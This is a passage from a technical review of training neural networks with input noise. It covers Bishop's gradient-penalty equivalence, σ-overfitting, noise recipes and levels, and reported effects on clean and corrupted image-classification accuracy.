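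Input noise changes w·x by a normal random amount with standard deviation s = σ‖w‖. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw N falls below z. The average of Φ(z + sM) over a second standard normal draw M is therefore the probability that N − sM falls below z, and N − sM is itself normal, with variance 1 + s². This gives

E[Φ(w·(x + δ) − θ)] = Φ( (w·x − θ) / √(1 + σ²‖w‖²) )

Averaging over noise thus divides the weights and threshold of each hidden unit by a constant, which makes its S-curve less steep. This result carries over to the whole network because the output unit only adds up the hidden units. With σ = 0.1, a weight vector of length 3.6 shrinks by about 6%, and one of length 50 shrinks to 9.8. The shrunken length is always below 1/σ, which is 10 here. Reed and colleagues compare this with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training.

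They checked the formula on a network with two inputs and three hidden units at σ = 0.1. On a 64 × 64 grid, the rescaled network differed by 0.0145 (root mean square) from an average over 2000 noisy samples per point. Rescaling took a few seconds, while sampling took about 20 hours on a 20 MHz personal computer.

Rescaling the sigmoids does not reproduce the full effect of training with noise, although Reed and colleagues present it as a way to get the same benefits without the extra computation. The formula gives the average output, but training minimises the average loss. The average squared error is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output. Rescaling reproduces the change in the average output but omits the variance, which is the source of Bishop's gradient penalty. Rescaling a trained network is better understood as a fast, exact version of what Reed and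 Marks did when they averaged their overfitted network's outputs over noisy inputs. In their textbook, they suggest using it this way, after training, with the scaling chosen by cross-validation. The exact formula fails for networks with several hidden layers or a nonlinear output, and nearly all modern classifiers are of this kind.

### When the approximation fails

Bishop's result needs small noise, ample data and a flexible model.

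Whether noise counts as small depends on how quickly the network's output changes with its input. If the output is a wave, sin(kx), averaging over the noise multiplies its height by exp(−k²σ²/2), which the second-order expansion approximates as 1 − k²σ²/2. At kσ = 0.5 the two factors are 0.882 and 0.875. At kσ = 2 they are 0.135 and −1, so the expansion gives the averaged wave the wrong sign. The same σ can therefore be small for one network but large for another, and it can become large during training as the network learns finer detail. Modern networks usually use ReLUs, units that output max(0, z), which make the logits piecewise linear in the input. The logits' second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where the expansion does not apply, and noise of a realistic size crosses many kinks.

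The noise must also have mean zero. Clipping shifts the mean on very dark and very bright pixels by an amount proportional to σ, so the first-order term no longer averages out there and, for small σ, is larger than the σ² penalty. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) treats the related case of impulse noise, which corrupts randomly chosen pixels instead of adding a little noise to all of them. In its expansion, a first-order part penalises input gradients, weighted by pixel values, and a second-order part penalises sharp curvature.

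With limited data, a flexible network can fit every training target exactly. The curvature term then also vanishes, this time because r is zero at each training point. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) uses this argument to conclude that training settles on functions that are flat near the data. Such functions can still be steep between training points. For example, if the training points are x = 0 with target 0 and x = 1 with target 1, the straight line between them has slope 1 throughout. The kernel formula with σ = 0.1 gives the function that noise training would reach with unlimited flexibility. That function is almost perfectly flat at both points but has a slope of 25 halfway between them. Reed and Marks note that noise training reduces the gradient at the training points, whereas regularisation usually aims to reduce it for all x. On images, most of the input space is far from any training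 point, so the penalty does little to constrain the network directly there.

If a model is not flexible enough, its errors need not average to zero. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adding noise to the input of a model* that if predictions overshoot or undershoot on average, the curvature term may reward very high curvature. The same applies to any network that is still training, because Bishop's argument concerns only the minimum.

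### Penalising the gradient directly

Bishop's theory suggests computing the gradient penalty directly and minimising it together with the clean loss, instead of adding noise. He recommended this approach, arguing in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) that explicit penalties are more flexible, can encode prior knowledge (for example, that shifting a handwritten character does not change its identity) and need less computation. He compared the two methods on data from monitoring oil flows in pipelines, using ten noisy copies of each example. He plotted training error against the strength of the noise or penalty, but training error cannot show which method generalises better.

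The argument about computation depended on the algorithms of the time, which used the whole training set at each step and therefore needed many stored copies of it. Current training uses small batches with fresh noise and stores no copies. A gradient penalty, by contrast, requires back-propagating through a gradient computation, which considerably increases the computation per step.

Gaussian noise and a penalty on the squared input gradients have performed similarly on clean test data. Rifai and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The test error was 1.82% with plain training, 1.33% with noise and 1.31% with the penalty, so the last two differed by two of the 10,000 test images. On USPS, a smaller digit collection, both methods reached 4.85%, against 5.74% for plain training. Combining them lowered the error further, to 1.19% on MNIST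 and 4.6% on USPS. According to Rifai and colleagues, the combination does better because a gradient penalty alone guarantees flatness only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of each example, while evaluating the penalty at noisy inputs also discourages large second derivatives and so extends the flat region.

On corrupted images, the penalty reproduces much less of the effect. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 separately with plain training, gradient regularisation and Gaussian noise. They tuned the strength of each method by grid search and tested on CIFAR-10-C. They report accuracy for each of the 15 corruptions, and averaging these by corruption group gives the following results.

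| Training | Three noise corruptions | Twelve other corruptions | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.9% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Gradient regularisation | 69.6% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Noise on every image (σ = 0.05) | 84.6% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Noise on half of each batch (σ = 0.1) | 89.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |

Compared with plain training, gradient regularisation gained 3.7 points, noise on every image 5.9, and noise on half of each batch 10.4. Kireev and colleagues conclude that gradient regularisation has a limited effect and cannot explain the gains from noise, although the two methods are equivalent for sufficiently small σ.

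The results for individual corruptions suggest that the penalty is a weaker version of adding noise to every image. Both improved accuracy on pixelation and JPEG compression and reduced it on fog and contrast loss, but noise had larger effects. On fog, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 83.1% with the penalty and to 71.5% with noise. The penalty did slightly better than noise across the twelve non-noise corruptions because it did less harm. Neither did as well as adding noise to half of each batch, which avoids σ-overfitting.

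The comparison is an imperfect test of Bishop's theory because Kireev and colleagues used a method, introduced by Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun in 1992, that penalises the gradient of the loss rather than that of the outputs. For two classes, the squared gradient of the loss is (p − y)²‖∇a‖². This averages to Bishop's p(1 − p)‖∇a‖² when the predicted probabilities are correct, but it is much smaller for a network that has fitted its training labels too confidently. Penalising the gradient of the outputs might have done somewhat better, but that penalty would still have been local. Noise with σ = 0.05 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 2.8, and the loss over a region that large depends on much more than the slope at its centre.

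### Noise in hidden layers

Noise can also enter a network after the input. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) studied noise at every layer, mostly in networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs, and found that additive Gaussian noise beat dropout in ordinary supervised training on MNIST. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the penalty for classifiers and regression networks that receive noise at the input and at every hidden layer. Let σₖ be the noise level at layer k, with the input as layer 0, and let Jₖ be the Jacobian from layer k to the output, which is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every unit in that layer. Noise adds

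½ Σₖ σₖ² Tr(Jₖᵀ H Jₖ)

plus a remainder with higher derivatives. Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix, and H holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For half the squared error, H is the identity, and the penalty is the sum of the squared slopes. With noise at the input only, this is Bishop's result. For cross-entropy, H depends only on the predicted probabilities, and the trace is the variance of the logits' slopes across classes, weighted by those probabilities. A slope that all the logits share carries no penalty, because softmax ignores it.

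The penalty falls most heavily on the last layers. Noise added at the input or at any layer passes through all the layers above it, so the slopes of the last layer affect all the noise in the network. Camuto and colleagues trained six-layer networks to fit a sum of sine waves and found that the weights were smaller in each successive layer with noise, but not without it. The networks trained with noise also learned functions with weaker high-frequency components, so their output oscillated less as the input changed.

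They also compared the penalty with the remainder, which they estimated from 1000 noise draws. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, the penalty was larger than the remainder for every batch they tried at initialisation, with noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and at each of the first 100 training steps. When they trained networks on photographs of house numbers, replacing the noise with the explicit penalty gave similar test losses throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty explains how noise injection affects performance on clean data in networks of this size. It doesn't conflict with the findings of Kireev and colleagues, whose test images lay far from the training images.

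### Analyses from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly extends the result to other kinds of noise and to behaviour during training. When the variance of the noise differs by direction, so does the strength of the penalty. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) adds bodily artefacts to brain recordings and shows that, to leading order, this penalises a decoder's sensitivity in the directions where the artefacts vary most. The proof requires either small errors or negligible curvature in those directions, so the approximation improves as the decoder converges.

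*Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) applies Bishop's argument to an image generator, adding noise to the input that specifies what to draw. The training target is random noise unrelated to that input, so the best prediction's errors average to zero for any input. Under this condition, the curvature term can be dropped.

Two other papers look at training, which Bishop's result does not cover. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) analyses separately how input noise and a Jacobian penalty affect the gradients that update the weights. Noise with variance τ² adds τ² to the variance of the data in every direction. In an experiment with τ² = 0.25, this changed which component dominated the gradient.

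Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, study a ReLU network with far more units than its data require, as is usual in deep learning. They multiply each input coordinate by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation κ, so a black pixel stays black. Up to an error term that they bound, the average loss is the squared error of a smoothed network plus a penalty that depends on the weights and the data. The smoothing replaces the kink in each ReLU with a gradual bend, much as rescaling flattens a sigmoid, and the penalty again comes from the scatter of the output. If the network is wide enough, gradient descent reduces the loss on the clean training data at a steady geometric rate until it reaches a floor, which in this setting is higher when the noise is stronger.

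## How much noise to add, and to how many examples

Bishop's analysis assumes that every training example receives noise, so only the noise level σ has to be chosen. Deep-learning recipes also vary the share of examples that receive noise. Kireev and colleagues found that adding noise to half of each batch worked better on CIFAR-10-C than adding it to every image.

### Three recipes

The recipes in use differ in which noise levels the network meets during training.

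| Recipe | Noise levels in training | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed σ on every image | σ only | Kireev and colleagues, as a baseline |
| σ drawn uniformly from 0 to a maximum, on every image | Everything from 0 to the maximum | Ford and colleagues; Yin and colleagues |
| One fixed σ on half of each batch | 0 and σ | Rusak and colleagues |

Yin and colleagues set the maximum at 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet. Papers that use the uniform recipe report this maximum as σ, which makes their figures hard to compare with those in other papers. With σ = 0.4 under this recipe, the average noise level during training is 0.2, and about a quarter of the training images have noise below 0.1. Under Rusak and colleagues' recipe, σ = 0.4 means that every noisy image has exactly that noise level.

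### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev and colleagues found that training with a fixed σ on every image can produce a network that does well at that noise level but worse at both lower and higher levels, which they called σ-overfitting. To measure it, they took 1000 random CIFAR-10 test images, added noise at levels from 0 to 0.1, and averaged the cross-entropy loss over images and noise draws. They compared four networks, each trained differently: standard training, σ = 0.05 on every image, σ = 0.1 on half of each batch, and adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1.

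The network trained with noise on every image had its lowest loss on images with noise just below σ = 0.05. Its loss rose above and below that level, so it did worse on clean images than on slightly noisy ones. Adding noise to only half of each batch reduced this problem, and the adversarially trained network did not have it.

The same paper gives the accuracy of each recipe on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with every tenth class.

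| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half of each batch | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

On CIFAR-10, adding noise to half of each batch worked better than adding it to every image, for both clean and corrupted test images. The gap grew with the severity of the corruption, from 1.8 points at the mildest level to 7.7 at the strongest.

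This comparison does not isolate the effect of the share of noisy images, because σ also differed. It was 0.05 with noise on every image and 0.1 with noise on half. Kireev and colleagues chose these levels from five values between 0.02 and 0.2 by accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Keeping half of each batch clean seems to let the network benefit from stronger noise. Choosing σ on the test corruptions favours both recipes, though probably only slightly with so few candidate values.

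On ImageNet-100, adding noise to every training image did not help. Kireev and colleagues tried ten noise levels from 0.001 to 0.6, and the smallest worked best. A σ of 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring brightness values in an 8-bit image, so the best network was trained with almost no noise. On corrupted images, it still scored 0.8 points below standard training. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to σ-overfitting, but such a small gap between two training runs could be partly chance.

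Adding noise to half of each batch raised corruption accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 7.7 points but did not remove σ-overfitting. When Kireev and colleagues tested this network at noise levels up to 1, its loss peaked near σ = 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45. The network handled clean images and heavy noise better than the moderate noise in between.

Networks that recover a set of numbers from an image, instead of choosing a class, show the same effect. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) describes such networks trained on images with noise of σ = 0.055. As the networks got larger, their training error on noisy inputs slowly fell, but their error on clean test images and at other noise levels rose. The extra capacity therefore went into fitting that particular amount of noise.

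### Why it happens

Kireev and colleagues base their explanation on the thin shell that noisy copies of an image form around it. For CIFAR-10, the shell's radius is about 2.77 at σ = 0.05 and about 2.22 at σ = 0.04. This gap is more than fifteen times the standard deviation of the noise's length, so a network trained at σ = 0.05 is almost never trained on an input at the distance typical of σ = 0.04, let alone a clean one. Noise training minimises the average loss on the shell and puts no limit on the loss inside it, whereas adversarial training minimises the worst loss within a ball that includes the clean image at its centre.

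The contrast between shell and ball is weaker than it looks. Kireev and colleagues computed their adversarial examples with a single gradient step as long as the ball's radius, so these examples also lie on the ball's surface, except where clipping moves them. Yet the network did not overfit to that distance.

They suggest that the size of the perturbation explains the difference. Their best adversarial radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, while the noise had a length of 2.77 or 5.54. A network that correctly classifies a point 0.1 away from an image is likely to classify the image itself correctly too, since its output has little room to change. But size can't be the whole explanation if the harm at σ = 0.001 on ImageNet-100 is real, because that noise has a length of only about 0.39.

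The shell shows where the network lacks training examples, but not why it fails there. Networks often perform well on inputs between those they were trained on, but the loss peak at σ = 0.2 shows that this one did not. The network may learn to remove a specific kind of noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) compares several noise distributions at σ = 0.5 and reports the best accuracy whenever the test noise came from the same distribution as the training noise. A network could also tune its processing to one noise level, since an image has enough pixels to estimate that level precisely. Randomised smoothing, which also adds noise at test time, avoids the problem by using the same σ in training and testing.

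Another possibility is batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using averages from training. If every training image is noisy, these averages describe noisy images and may not suit clean ones. Kireev and colleagues did not test this, although they cite work in which recomputing the averages at test time improved accuracy on corrupted images. They also note a similarity to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks resists those attacks but fails against iterative ones. They leave open whether the two have a common cause.

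### One level or several

If the network fails at noise levels it has not seen, a remedy is to train it on many levels. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) does this with the uniform recipe, to keep the network from memorising a single noise scale.

Rusak and colleagues compared training with a fixed noise level σ to training with σ drawn from the set 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. They found that a single well-chosen σ was enough (about 0.5 for ImageNet-C). The network trained with σ = 0.5 scored 49.4% on ImageNet-C, and the one trained with the set scored 49.2%. On the twelve corruptions that are not noise, they scored 47.1% and 45.2% respectively.

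The totals hide a difference that fits σ-overfitting. On ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, which uses the same five levels as the set, the network trained with the set scored 67% and the one trained with σ = 0.5 scored 58%, even though 0.5 is stronger than any of those levels. The network trained with σ = 0.5 had to handle levels between the two it had trained on, where Kireev and colleagues found that loss peaks. Its advantage on the other corruptions may have little to do with using a single level, because the set's average σ is only 0.2. A fairer test would compare a single σ with a range that has the same average strength.

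Varying the kind of noise as well as its size seems to help more. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images the same size as those in CIFAR-10. They report the average error over 19 corruptions, four of which are noise.

| Training | Clean error | Error on all 19 corruptions | Error on the 15 that are not noise |
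|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.2% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Random changes of ℓ2 length up to 2.5 | 29.0% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| Mixture of three kinds of noise, ten sizes each | 26.0% | 39.3% | 41.8% |

Random changes with an ℓ2 length of 2.5 are close to Gaussian noise with σ = 0.045. Used alone, they improved robustness only to noise. The mixture combined them with uniform noise and with pixels randomly set to extreme values. It lowered the error on the other corruptions too, and raised the error on clean images by less than the ℓ2 changes alone did. Because the mixture varies both the kind and the size of the noise, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

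### Small noisy shares

Adding noise to half of each batch is a convention, but much smaller shares can work. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, varied the share and σ together on CIFAR-10. It trained a ResNet-18 at σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with noisy shares of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. It ran every combination ten times, for 100 epochs (passes over the training set), and tested each network on clean images and on images with noise at its own training level.

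Adding noise to 5% of the training examples substantially improved accuracy on noisy images, and the gains levelled off beyond about 10%. On clean images, accuracy stayed fairly stable at σ = 0.1 whatever the share of noisy examples, but at 0.3 and 0.5 it fell as the share grew. The researchers recommend σ = 0.1 or 0.3 as the best balance and conclude that 10% noisy data is enough.

That conclusion holds only when the noise in deployment matches the noise in training. Every noisy test used the training σ, so the experiment could not detect σ-overfitting, and it did not include other corruptions such as fog or JPEG compression. The result therefore does not conflict with Rusak and colleagues' choice of 50%, which they made for a test with many kinds of corruption. It shows that most of the batch can be clean images without reducing robustness to the training noise.

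### How large σ should be

The best σ depends on the images. Ford and colleagues trained networks at several noise strengths and tested each on the noise distribution it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. On ImageNet, accuracy fell far more slowly, from 73.9% at σ = 0.1 to 65.2% at 0.4 and 54.0% at 0.8.

Researchers probably use larger values of σ on ImageNet than on datasets of 32 × 32 images because ImageNet images have higher resolution. An object in a 224 × 224 image covers about seven times as many pixels in each direction as the same object in a 32 × 32 image. Averaging a block of k × k pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by k, so a network can average away much more noise on ImageNet.

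Too much noise can be worse than none. On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues' network scored 76.3% with standard training, 81.2% with the uniform recipe at a maximum noise level of 0.1, and 74.7% at a maximum of 0.4.

At the extreme, the network loses almost everything specific to individual images. The kernel formula shows why. When σ is much larger than the distances between images, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) is close to 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ². Averaged over the training images of one class, this becomes

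1 − (‖x − μ‖² + s²) / 2σ²

where μ is the class's average image, or centroid, and s² is the mean squared distance of its images from μ. Apart from the constant s², the score of a class depends only on how far the input is from its centroid. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) confirms this picture for small networks on MNIST and two similar data sets. With noise so strong that hardly any of the image remained, the networks' average outputs matched a centroid model closely. The same model also reproduced the fall in clean accuracy as the noise grew.

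A σ that works well in one study may not work well in another, even on the same problem. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes classifiers trained on simulated radar images with Gaussian noise. The researchers chose σ by accuracy on a validation set of real radar images, and the best value was significantly higher than earlier work had found for other networks. They presume that strong noise made the classifier less sensitive to the background and to individual pixel values. Tuning σ on held-out images that resemble those the classifier will face, as they did, is a good general rule.

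### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Rusak and colleagues tried noise training on ImageNet both from random weights and from a network already trained on clean images. For the second approach, they fine-tuned PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with noise for 30 to 90 epochs at a low learning rate (the size of each parameter update). Training from random weights for 120 epochs gave worse results, though they give no figures for the difference.

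Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network from scratch for 130 epochs with a maximum σ of 0.4. It scored 42.7% on ImageNet-C, against 38.8% without noise. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture with σ = 0.4 on half of each batch and reached 49.5%, against 41.6% without noise. Their gain was about twice as large, but fine-tuning may explain only part of the difference, because the recipes also differ in the share of noisy examples and in how they draw σ. Fine-tuning is also not essential, since Kireev and colleagues gained 7.7 points on ImageNet-100 when training from random weights.

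### Errors that change the noise level

Several common mistakes give a network a different amount of noise from the intended σ. Most cause no error message, and training still appears to work.

- **Pixel scale.** A σ of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. On a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, it corresponds to 0.2.
- **Variance in place of standard deviation.** Papers write both N(0, σ²) and N(0, σ). Passing the variance to a function that expects the standard deviation turns σ = 0.1 into 0.01.
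- **Noise after normalisation.** Most pipelines subtract the average colour and divide by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues add noise and clip before this step. Adding it afterwards reduces an intended σ of 0.5 to about 0.11 on the pixel scale.
- **Clipping after normalisation.** Normalised ImageNet values run from about −2.1 to 2.6. A noise function that clips to the range from 0 to 1 at this point discards most of the image, because every value below the average colour becomes 0.
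- **Noise before resizing.** Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. Halving its width and height by averaging 2 × 2 blocks also halves σ.

The German Aerospace Center study describes both normalisation and noise but does not give their order, which affects the strength of the noise. Normalisation for CIFAR-10 usually divides pixel values by 0.2 to 0.25, so noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 would amount to roughly 0.02, 0.07 and 0.11 on the original pixel scale if the noise was added after normalisation.

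Clipping weakens the noise even when it is done in the right place. On a 224 × 224 colour image, unclipped noise with σ = 0.5 would have an L2 norm of about 194. Rusak and colleagues report an average of 135 after clipping, the same as unclipped noise with σ = 0.35. When they needed noise with an exact norm, they rescaled it to compensate for clipping.

Saving noisy images as JPEG files changes the fine pattern of the noise in a way that no value of σ describes. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained Inception network classified 57% of images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C when they added the noise in memory. It classified only 10% correctly on the published JPEG files of the same corruption, although people can hardly see the difference. Rusak and colleagues' recipe held up much better on saved files. Their Inception network, trained with σ = 0.4, averaged 60.8% over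 all five severities of the saved Gaussian noise files, against 40.3% for Ford and colleagues' network.

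## The effect on accuracy for clean test data

Training with noise gave the small networks of the 1990s large gains on new data. Most deep image classifiers, however, lose between 0.5 and 3 percentage points of clean accuracy when trained at the noise levels that make them robust to noisy images. Some experiments find gains, usually of less than one point, from weak noise, noise in only a few epochs, or noise on part of each image.

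### Losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The clearest evidence comes from training the same network with and without noise, with all else equal. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reports this comparison for two networks on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. Lopes, Yin and colleagues used the uniform recipe, as did Ford and colleagues, while Kireev and colleagues added noise to half of each batch.

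| Data and network | Noise in training | Clean accuracy without noise | Clean accuracy with noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | σ up to 0.1 | 96.2% | 94.1% | Lopes and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake-112 | σ up to 0.1 | 96.8% | 94.6% | Lopes and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | σ = 0.1, half of each batch | 95.1% | 93.2% | Kireev and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | σ up to 0.1 | 76.4% | 75.6% | Lopes and colleagues |
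| ImageNet, ResNet-200 | σ up to 0.1 | 78.6% | 78.7% | Lopes and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ResNet-200 | σ up to 0.2 | 78.6% | 78.1% | Lopes and colleagues |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | σ up to 0.1 | 75.9% | 75.5% | Ford and colleagues |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | σ up to 0.4 | 75.9% | 74.2% | Ford and colleagues |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | σ up to 0.8 | 75.9% | 72.4% | Ford and colleagues |

On CIFAR-10, training with noise raised the Wide ResNet's error from 3.8% to 5.9%, an increase of more than half. Very weak noise does not seem to improve accuracy either. Ford and colleagues trained the same architecture at σ = 0.00625, about one and a half brightness steps of an 8-bit image. It scored 96.0% on test images with that much noise, close to the 96.2% that Lopes and colleagues measured on clean images for a model trained without noise.

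ImageNet classifiers lose less accuracy at the same σ, probably because a network can average away more of the noise in larger images. The ResNet-200 gained 0.1 points with the weaker noise, but that is only 50 of the 50,000 validation images, a difference that a change of random seed could produce. With the stronger noise it lost half a point. A very large network can apparently train on weak noise without losing accuracy, but the table contains no clear gain.

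Kireev and colleagues chose the noise level σ by accuracy on corrupted images, so their results show how much clean accuracy is lost in gaining robustness and may miss a noise level that is better for clean images. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to half of each batch lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Adding noise to every image lowered it by only 0.2 points, but that noise, with a σ of 0.001, was nearly invisible.

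Lopes and colleagues set a minimum clean accuracy for each network and chose the setting most robust to noise among those that reached it. If none did, they chose the one with the highest clean accuracy. Noise on the whole image never reached the Wide ResNet's minimum of 96.5%, so the 94.1% for whole-image noise is the highest clean accuracy among the noise levels they tried.

### Accuracy on training images and on test images

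Noise regularises deep networks in the sense that it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. Ford and colleagues measured both accuracies on clean ImageNet images.

| Maximum σ in training | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | 75.9% | 15.6 points |
| 0.1 | 90.8% | 75.5% | 15.3 points |
| 0.4 | 87.7% | 74.2% | 13.5 points |
| 0.8 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 12.2 points |

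From the first row to the last, training accuracy falls by 6.9 points and test accuracy by 3.5, so the gap between them shrinks by 3.4 points. A regulariser improves test accuracy when it narrows this gap by more than it lowers training accuracy. Noise improved test accuracy in Koistinen and Holmström's small samples, but not here.

Networks trained with Gaussian noise can also have a generalisation gap on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.15, Ford and colleagues' network classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly and 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. These networks received fresh noise in every pass, which Plaut and Hinton had found essential for stopping a network from fitting the noise.

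A network can still reach 99.9% because a noisy training image can remain closer to its own original than to any other training image. Noise with σ = 0.15 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 8.3, almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. Suppose the nearest other training image is at a distance of 8 from the original. By Pythagoras, it is √(8.3² + 8²), or about 11.5, from the noisy copy, while the original is only 8.3 away. A network with enough parameters can therefore label every noisy training image correctly by recognising the individual image. Fresh noise prevents the network from fitting the noise, but it can still memorise the training images, and a test image has no memorised original for the network to recognise.

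Ford and colleagues also found that errors in noise are spread across many test images rather than concentrated in a few hard ones. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images were misclassified in at least one in a thousand noise draws. They compare the gap between training and test images with a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, who found that robustness to adversarial examples also transfers poorly from training images to test images.

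Membership inference, a type of privacy attack, is another way to measure memorisation. The attacker sees only a network's output probabilities and guesses whether a given image was in its training set. Kolomyaki and colleagues ran such attacks on classifiers trained on 10,520 CIFAR-10 images for 120 epochs. They scored each attack by the probability that it ranks a random training image above a random unseen one, so 0.5 means random guessing.

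The attack scored 0.782 against a network trained without noise. With multiplicative noise of strength κ, the score fell to 0.692 at κ = 0.5, 0.585 at κ = 1.2 and 0.543 at κ = 1.8. Strong noise thus removes most of what the attacker can exploit, but at these strengths it also greatly reduces accuracy. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, a network trained at κ = 1.8 classified only 49.88% of clean test images correctly.

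### What decides whether noise helps

The amount of noise matters most for accuracy on clean test data. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* varied how many of 100 training epochs used noisy images, with clean images in the rest. The error rates with Gaussian noise were as follows.

| Epochs with noise, out of 100 | Clean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
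| 0 | 25.7% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 24.9% | 47.5% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 46.3% |
| 33 | 26.0% | 43.9% |
| 50 | 28.3% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 50.7% |

Training with noise for ten epochs lowered the clean error by 0.8 points, several times the stated margins of about 0.1. This is the best evidence here that Gaussian noise on the whole image can improve clean accuracy in a modern network. Noise in every epoch raised the error by 17.7 points, which fits σ-overfitting, since that network never trained on a clean image. It also did worse on corrupted images than networks that trained on noise in only a tenth of the epochs. Impulse noise gave a similar small gain, with a clean error of 24.9% after 20 noisy epochs.

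In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, increasing the share of noisy training data reduced clean accuracy mainly at the higher noise levels.

Architecture seems to matter as well. Kolomyaki and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with multiplicative noise and tested them on clean images. The first was a multilayer perceptron, which connects every input value to every hidden unit, with one layer of 4096 hidden units. Noise of about κ = 0.2 improved its accuracy, even though training already included dropout, label smoothing, random crops and flips. The paper plots this gain but does not report its size. The second network had four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Its accuracy stayed at the baseline of about 71% at κ = 0.2. Stronger noise steadily reduced the accuracy of both networks.

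A likely reason is that a multilayer perceptron has no built-in preference for patterns that span neighbouring pixels. It can attach large weights to single pixels, which increases the training loss when those pixels are noisy. Convolution and pooling already combine neighbouring pixels, so there is less for noise to correct. The experiment does not prove this, because the networks also differed in their optimiser, dropout rates and use of batch normalisation.

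Kolomyaki and colleagues also found a case where the same kind of noise did not help a perceptron. They simulated five workers training a network with 128 hidden units on MNIST. A server sent the workers training data over a noisy wireless channel and averaged their weights. Test accuracy fell as the noise grew, and with strong noise it fell much further when each worker took more training steps between averages. Kolomyaki and colleagues suspect that the extra steps let the workers fit the noise. Each worker reuses the data it has received until the next transmission, so the experiment resembles training on the fixed noisy copies used in the 1980s and 1990s.

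Recent evidence on small training sets is less encouraging than the early results, which suggested that noise would help there. *Noise Injection*, a 2025 paper on datasets of limited size (not the 1997 article of the same title by Grandvalet and colleagues), compared classifiers trained with and without noise in several runs. It measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On test data like the training data, noise lowered the AUROC in three runs, from 0.925 to 0.905, from 0.999 to 0.971 and from 0.895 to 0.790.

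On data from a different distribution, noise raised the AUROC in the same three runs, by 0.027, 0.047 and 0.052. Most of these gains are no larger than the spread between repetitions. In the two runs with accuracy figures, accuracy on this data fell slightly with noise, from 0.726 to 0.723 and from 0.694 to 0.688. In one run, the classifiers trained with and without noise both wrongly labelled about 88% of the negative examples in this data as positive.

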